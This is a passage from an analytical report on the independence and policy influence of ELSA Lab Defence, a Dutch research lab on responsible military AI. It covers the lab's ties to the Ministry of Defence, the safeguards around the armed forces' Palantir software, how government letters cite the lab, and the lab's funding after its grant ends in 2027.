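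Still, the strategy contains uncomfortable subjects that are missing from the lab's published list of cases. For example, the ministry wants to use AI to analyse how staff join and leave, predict shortages and deploy people more effectively, which raises questions of privacy and fairness for its own employees. The strategy also discusses autonomous weapons. The ministry supports banning those that cannot comply with international law and regulating the rest. Neither the ministry nor the partners have explained in their public descriptions how the consortium chose its cases, or whether a partner could block one.

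### Publication and advice

The lab's publication policy is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Neither the policy nor the coalition's criteria specify who decides what is necessary. The criteria, as worded in full on the Mondai page, require a lab to make its validated insights available to its participants and "the associated national AI ecosystem", which does not necessarily include everyone.

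The partners' public descriptions don't mention whether the ministry may check drafts for military secrets, which would be normal in this field, or hold back embarrassing conclusions, which would be a more serious limit on the lab's independence. They therefore don't show how free the researchers are. At least some of the work is public. The Netherlands AI Coalition published a collection of the lab's case studies in 2025, and a government letter cited it that December.

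The lab's independence would matter most in advice on actual systems, but this is where there is the least evidence. Neither the government's papers nor the partners' pages cite any published advice from the lab on a particular system that the armed forces were about to buy or use. A case study is not quite the same, because it can test a method on a realistic example without including advice on whether the ministry should go ahead.

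The ministry does have a system on which such advice would be useful. In a letter to Parliament dated 29 June, the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) explained its policy on AI decision-support systems, which help commanders to process large amounts of data. The armed forces use software from the American company Palantir and want to replace it with a European system. Until then, three safeguards apply:

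- only Palantir employees who have Dutch nationality and the required security screening may have access to the network;
- all data stay under Dutch control in the ministry's own private cloud;
- Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises, and can see only metadata.

These safeguards cover dependence on a supplier and data security. They do not cover what a commander should do with a doubtful recommendation, or who is responsible for a bad one, although decision support is one of the lab's cases. The letter does not mention the lab. Its subject was digital sovereignty, so the ministry may have handled the other questions elsewhere, perhaps with the lab's help, but an outsider could not tell this from the letter.

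### What closeness gains and what it may cost

A defence lab would have trouble doing its work without close contact with the ministry. NL AIC wanted realistic case studies, and the ministry has the systems, bases and soldiers. In the 4TU.Ethics post, TNO's Ivana Akrum argued for good communication between designers, who know which parts of a design are vital, and builders, who know what will work in practice. Researchers and the officials who buy equipment also need to talk to each other, because otherwise the researchers may write requirements that nobody can put into a contract.

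Close ties to the ministry also make officials more likely to listen to the lab. An official who has helped test a method is more likely to use it than one who was only sent it.

The first drawback is that the consortium's membership limits whose views the researchers readily hear. Akrum wrote that the values behind a design should be those "of the many and not the few", and that researchers should ask critically which public an application will affect. For a military system, that public includes civilians in the country where the Dutch forces operate. They have no representative in the consortium, and a Dutch opinion survey will not reach them. The researchers always have access to the ministry's view of what matters, but they have to seek out the views of these civilians.

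The warning about legitimacy in the coalition's position paper concerns ELSA research in general, but it applies to ELSA Lab Defence because the lab's main partner in government is also its customer.

Researchers may soften their findings without being ordered to. Someone who hopes to return to a military base next year may choose a milder word or an easier case. There is no evidence that this has happened at ELSA Lab Defence, but it would be hard to see from outside, since a softened report looks much like one written when there was little to criticise. A published recommendation against a system that the ministry wanted would be far better evidence of independence than a project description that calls the lab independent.

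### How the government has used the lab

The ministry does not mention the lab in its 2023 strategy, which appeared eight months after the lab's launch and covers many of the same topics. In the strategy, the ministry promises more research on ethical questions and meaningful human control, and announces a framework of norms against which auditors can test algorithms. This framework is more standardised than the approach the lab's founders had in mind. The two approaches could be combined, with general norms for every algorithm and tailored advice for the difficult ones, but the ministry gave the lab no part in either.

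A year later the lab did appear in a paper to Parliament, a letter on innovation dated 23 May in which the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2024) responded to a motion about new technology, staffing and possible risks. To show that it pays attention to the risks, the ministry cited the lab's research on early warning systems that analyse text and images to counter disinformation, and on autonomous robots that retrieve wounded soldiers from the field. The ministry already wanted such robots, as its strategy had proposed unmanned systems for the last stretch of the medical chain. It described what the lab was studying but reported no results and no decision that the research had changed.

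The lab's founders had promised a "future-proof, independent, advisory ecosystem" for the responsible use of AI. In its letter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence wrote that it was important for the ministry to work on a "future-proof ecosystem" for the responsible use of AI, so that innovation has room and the ministry can stay strategically competitive. The ministry left out "independent" and "advisory". An official may simply have shortened a long phrase, but the new wording describes something the ministry builds for itself rather than a body that would advise it.

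The next mention came on 15 December, when the Dutch Ministries of Defence and Foreign Affairs (2025) replied to parliament's request that the government keep a leading role in the international dialogue on military AI. The ministries listed the Dutch expertise they draw on for REAIM, the series of international summits on responsible military AI. They included the lab's research on human control and liability, along with legal research at the Defence Academy, and cited the 2025 case studies in a footnote. They added that the Netherlands' coordinating role increases its diplomatic and strategic influence. The lab's research is therefore useful to the government even if it never changes a Dutch system.

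The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Digitale Transformatie Strategie*, dated July 2025, sets out plans for the ministry's own digital systems. It calls for the broad use of AI and for autonomous systems that make decisions within ethical and legal limits, but does not mention the lab, even as a source of advice on those limits.

In April 2026 two members of parliament asked whether the Netherlands could lead Europe in developing responsible AI, and what the government would soon do about it. In the written answers of 19 May, published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government pointed to REAIM and to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which the Netherlands was chairing. It also said the ministry was working on the responsible acquisition of AI and on ways to verify and validate military systems. The answers do not mention the lab, although its method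 was meant to support responsible acquisition.

The government has cited the lab when explaining how it deals with risk and what it can offer other countries, but not when describing its digital plans or the software it uses. This evidence comes from only a handful of public papers, and officials can use research without citing it. Still, the papers are better evidence that the lab helps the ministry account for its policy than that it helps shape that policy.

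### After the grant

The public plans for the agency have barely advanced since 2022. The Asser Institute still describes the independent ecosystem as a "project goal", and Leiden University describes it as something the project "aims to develop". Neither page lists a successor organisation, a budget or an opening date for the agency. The institute's planned platform for advice on individual projects would be a natural starting point, but its page does not show that it is running.

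The grant will probably end in September 2027, so the ministry is the obvious candidate to pay for an agency. In their letter of December 2025, the Dutch Ministries of Defence and Foreign Affairs wrote that Defence would keep investing in expertise on responsible military AI. They named the lab as one example but did not promise it any money. The only expansion they mentioned was of the Data Science Center of Excellence, which is part of the Defence Academy and therefore of the ministry.

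Ministry funding would remove the one well-documented safeguard, a research council between the ministry and the lab. The agency could still be independent, but it would need other safeguards, such as a budget fixed for several years, the right to choose some of its own cases, and the right to publish its conclusions after removing military secrets.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence expects the foundation of its European decision-support system to be ready in mid-2028. In June 2026 it was still working out the technical building blocks and comparing possible suppliers. The lab's method should be most useful at that stage. If the lab closes in September 2027 and no agency follows, its work will end before the armed forces start to use the system.
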